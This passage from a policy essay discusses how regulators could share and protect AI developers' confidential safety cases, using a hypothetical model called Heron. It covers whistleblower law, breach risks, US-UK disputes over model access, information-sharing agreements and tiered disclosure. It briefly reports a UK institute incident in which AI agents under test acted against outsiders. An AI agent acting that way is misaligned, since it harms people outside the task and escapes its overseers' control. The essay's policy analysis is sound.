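The body's own reviewers may also need to report wrongdoing, for example if a superior ordered them to approve Heron. In 2003 a US air marshal, Robert MacLean, told a reporter that his agency planned to remove marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The agency fired him for disclosing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean because only a regulation had made the information secret. Federal whistleblower law removes protection from a public disclosure only if a statute forbids it or the information is classified.

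A statute that kept safety cases secret would therefore take this protection away from a reviewer who went to the press. That is reasonable if the reviewer disclosed a working bypass of Heron's filters, but not if they disclosed an email from a politician demanding approval. The statute should cover the developer's secrets but not evidence of misconduct by officials. Reviewers should also be able to take the complete file to an inspector general or the responsible committee of Congress without asking their manager.

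Whistleblower protection also depends on which agency hosts the receiving body. The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that intelligence employees are among the groups whose protections are too weak, so reviewers at the National Security Agency would take a greater risk by speaking out than reviewers at CAISI. The foundation also reports that a Senate committee unanimously advanced a bill to strengthen protections for federal contractors, which could help the outside experts the body would hire in busy months.

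## Can one submission serve several governments and agencies?

The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model, may have to describe the same safeguards to California, New York, the European Commission and, if Congress passes one of the pending bills, a federal regulator. Their requirements overlap but differ. If someone stole Heron's weights and injured people with them, the developer would have five days to report the theft under the EU's Code of Practice, 72 hours under New York's law and 15 days under California's. Its lawyers would have to check each report against the others.

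Every extra copy of a safety case also gives thieves another chance to steal it. If four bodies hold Heron's file and each has an independent 3% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 11% (1 − 0.97⁴). If one of the four is careless and has a 10% risk, the total rises to about 18%. A single shared store would mean fewer copies, but if officials from all four bodies could log in, a thief would need to fool only one official, at whichever body had the weakest security.

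Since the early 2000s, drug companies have been able to apply to regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan in a common format, with one section for local requirements. They still send each regulator a copy, but preparing the applications takes less work. Heron's developer could similarly write one core safety case and add a short local part for each government. If each body recorded the hash of the core, they could compare hashes to confirm that they had all received the same file, without showing it to each other. That would prevent the developer from describing its doubts more frankly in Brussels than in Sacramento.

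### The request to keep models from British testers

A developer's own government may object to it sharing its file with other governments, even if the developer is willing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US officials had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the US should also go first "because they're American companies", and called this existing policy for every new frontier model.

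The security reason for delaying access makes some sense for a model that finds software flaws, because defenders can repair their systems before more people can use it. It is less clear why a small team of allied testers had to wait. UK AISI's July incident, in which AI agents under test acted against outsiders, would have been a more specific reason for caution.

Developers had not always appeared to follow this policy, if it was already in place. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before launching the model on 1 September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time the institute had missed a major model. At about the same time, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just received the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, but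 not Mythos 5.1. Access to Anthropic's models therefore differed among three governments.

The US soon reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models, according to a Telegraph report from 11 October, which Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. By December, UK AISI had published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which it tested both models with their cyber safeguards off.

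The September request concerned models, but officials could make the same request about safety cases. It worked without any known legal order, and the US withdrew it without publishing criteria for future requests. A British or European body that relied on American developers' files could lose access to them just as suddenly, so it should seek a written agreement that limits how long a US review can delay a submission.

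### What governments have shared so far

Britain and the United States were still testing models together that summer. In July, UK AISI and CAISSI, then called CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and published their results a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

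The two institutes shared tests, results and a public conclusion. They did not need a confidential file from Moonshot, because the model was already available. The comparison with American models was more sensitive because the testers ran those models with their safeguards turned off, but the published results reveal little about how the safeguards work.

Their joint work on unreleased models is a closer precedent. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a 2024 agreement to run joint tests, share information and exchange staff. UK AISI says the agreement also covered shared access to models. Late that year, the two institutes published joint pre-deployment tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers had to trust both governments with unreleased models, but the governments were producing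 their own evidence rather than exchanging the developers' arguments.

Britain's newer agreements mostly cover methods. Under a May 2026 memorandum with Australia, the two countries' institutes aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks, compare testing practices and do joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that they may exchange staff. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time.

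The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, issued the following month and published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, covers good practice in evaluation, research priorities and exchanges of expertise. It does not mention developers' files. It acknowledges the powers of the EU's AI Office, which receives the Model Reports. Germany could not promise Britain copies of those reports on the Commission's behalf.

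Developers can also deal with a foreign government directly. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises UK AISI priority access to the company's models and more exchange of technical information. That could include parts of a safety case, but the company would choose which parts, and Britain would have no evident right to pass them on. All these arrangements show that governments can test models together, but they provide little evidence about whether one government would trust another with a developer's list of unrepaired weaknesses.

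### Legal rules for passing a file on

Governments have long exchanged secrets under agreements on classified information. The United States has had one with Britain since 1961 and one with the EU since 2007. The recipient promises to protect a document about as well as the sender does, show it only to cleared people who need it, and use it only for the agreed purpose. These agreements do not oblige a government to send anything, and they cover only classified material. Under such an agreement, the United States could send Britain the results of a classified test of Heron's hacking skills, but probably not Heron's training costs, unless an official had properly classified them.

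Unclassified trade secrets need a different arrangement, usually a memorandum between regulators. Drug regulators have used such memoranda for years. The FDA can give a foreign regulator a company's confidential commercial information if the regulator shows it has legal authority to protect the information and promises in writing not to release it. In 2017 the FDA and the EU extended their arrangement to trade secrets in factory inspection reports, so that European officials could read them in full.

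Such memoranda are quick to sign, but they are generally not binding and cannot override the recipient's public records laws. If the British copy of Heron's file leaked, the developer probably could not sue under the memorandum. The sending body should therefore check the recipient's confidentiality law and security before sending anything, and should be able to stop sending after a breach.

Most sharing arrangements also require the originator's consent before the recipient passes material on. If the US body sent Heron's annex to British officials, they could not forward it to Australian officials without asking the US body. But a safety case has two possible originators, because the developer wrote it and the first government supplied it. If both had to consent, the developer could keep a critical passage from any regulator it disliked. The law could instead name the bodies that may receive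 the file, set the security they need, and require the developer's consent only for sharing with anyone else.

Courts can override the consent rule. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the publication of seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The British government had warned that publication could damage intelligence-sharing, but an American court had already made similar facts public. A developer should assume that a foreign court might order the release of material that the court's own government had promised to keep secret.

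Export controls can block the transfer of a document as well as a model. American rules already restrict some technology for intrusion software and for dangerous pathogens, so parts of Heron's annex might need a licence before they went abroad. They might need one even if a British reviewer read them in Washington, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export. The intrusion software rules exempt reports that help people repair a flaw, but the exemption may not cover a regulator who is judging a safety case rather than repairing a flaw. Congress could write a broader exemption for files sent to approved regulators. Without one, the Commerce Department could decide which foreign reviewers saw the evidence, as it did with access to models in June.

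### Accepting another regulator's finding

A regulator can save more work by relying on another body's review. If four bodies each spent 40 person-weeks reviewing Heron, the total would be 160 person-weeks. If one did a full review and the other three each spent 10 person-weeks checking it, the total would be 70. The 10 person-weeks are a guess, but specialists are so scarce that even a smaller saving would matter.

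When governments rely on one another's reviews, they can all miss the same fault. Regulators around the world relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when they accepted the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, many regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019 before the FAA did, and the EU's regulator later carried out its own review before letting it fly again. If regulators had examined the aircraft more independently at the start, one of them might have found the fault earlier. Duplicate reviews of Heron would similarly give governments a chance to catch each other's mistakes.

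Britain's medicines regulator takes a middle course. Since 2024 it has offered a faster procedure for drugs that certain foreign regulators have already approved. The company supplies the foreign regulator's assessment with its application, and British officials aim to decide within 60 or 110 days, depending on the case, but they can still refuse. An AI regulator could likewise treat a foreign finding as evidence and concentrate on what the first review left out. For instance, if the US had examined only Heron's cyber capabilities, Britain could start with its biological capabilities.

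California's SB 53 already allows limited recognition of federal rules. Cal OES may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is about as strict as California's or stricter, and developers can then comply with that rule instead. This would spare Heron's developer a second incident report, but it does not require California to accept a federal judgement that Heron is safe.

### Different versions for different readers

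*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different groups of readers different information. Details of a model's development and use, such as its architecture, training data and computing power, would go only to government. Information on risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, which would reward participation.

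The scheme also limits which agencies see which information. A developer might send evidence of a dangerous biological capability to only some agencies. Companies and outside experts could receive reports without the developer's name, while trusted agencies would know who wrote them. Kolt and colleagues want any agency that receives reports to have good information security, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to act.

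This protects developers from competitors better than it protects the public from attackers. In Kolt and colleagues' cybersecurity example, the list of training hardware goes only to government, but descriptions of access controls and complete reports on stolen weights also go to rival developers and outside experts. For Heron, more people might read about gaps in the monitoring than about the model's size. Kolt and colleagues recognise that thieves could intercept reports or recipients could misuse them, and they expect outside experts to have strong security. They also acknowledge that their categories overlap, since a technique for aligning a model can be both a safeguard and a commercial secret. A safer version would sort each passage by both its subject and the harm its disclosure could do.

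No government appears to have adopted the whole scheme, but parts of it have appeared. Kolt and colleagues hoped to build on two regulatory regimes. President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025. Under the other, the EU's AI Act, the AI Office now receives detailed reports. California's confidential summaries and METR's access to unpublished reports also resemble parts of the scheme. In 2025, several large American developers agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. These channels developed separately, so a warning sent through one may never reach the people who read another.

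### The whole file or only the conclusion

A body that has reviewed Heron could send another government anything from one sentence to the entire submission.

| What it sends | What the recipient can do | What a thief could take from the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Conclusion only** | Learn that a review took place and how it ended | Almost nothing |
| **Finding with reasons, conditions and remaining doubts** | Decide which claims to examine again | Hints about where Heron is weak |
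| **Finding and main text** | Judge whether the argument holds together | The structure of the argument and a list of its weak points |
| **Whole file** | Repeat the review | Everything, including working attacks |

Sending only the conclusion is safest, but it can mislead the recipient. A foreign regulator that knew METR had agreed with Anthropic's "low" risk rating, but not why, might have applied the same rating to a stronger model. Even a sound conclusion may not cover the version of Heron sold in the recipient's country, where the filters or customers could be different.

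Sending the whole file lets the recipient find the first body's mistakes, but few recipients need all of it. A government that wants to understand the risk usually needs only a finding with reasons, provided the finding states the exact version and includes the file's hash. A regulator that must decide whether Heron can be sold also needs the main text. If it doubts a claim in the annex, its reviewers could read the annex in the first body's secure rooms and report their judgement without taking a copy. They might still need clearances or an export licence, which officials should arrange before a dispute arises.

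Urgent warnings should not have to wait for any of this. If someone finds a new way past Heron's biology filter, other governments need to know which versions are affected and what users should do until the filter is fixed. The first body can tell them within hours, usually without revealing the method.
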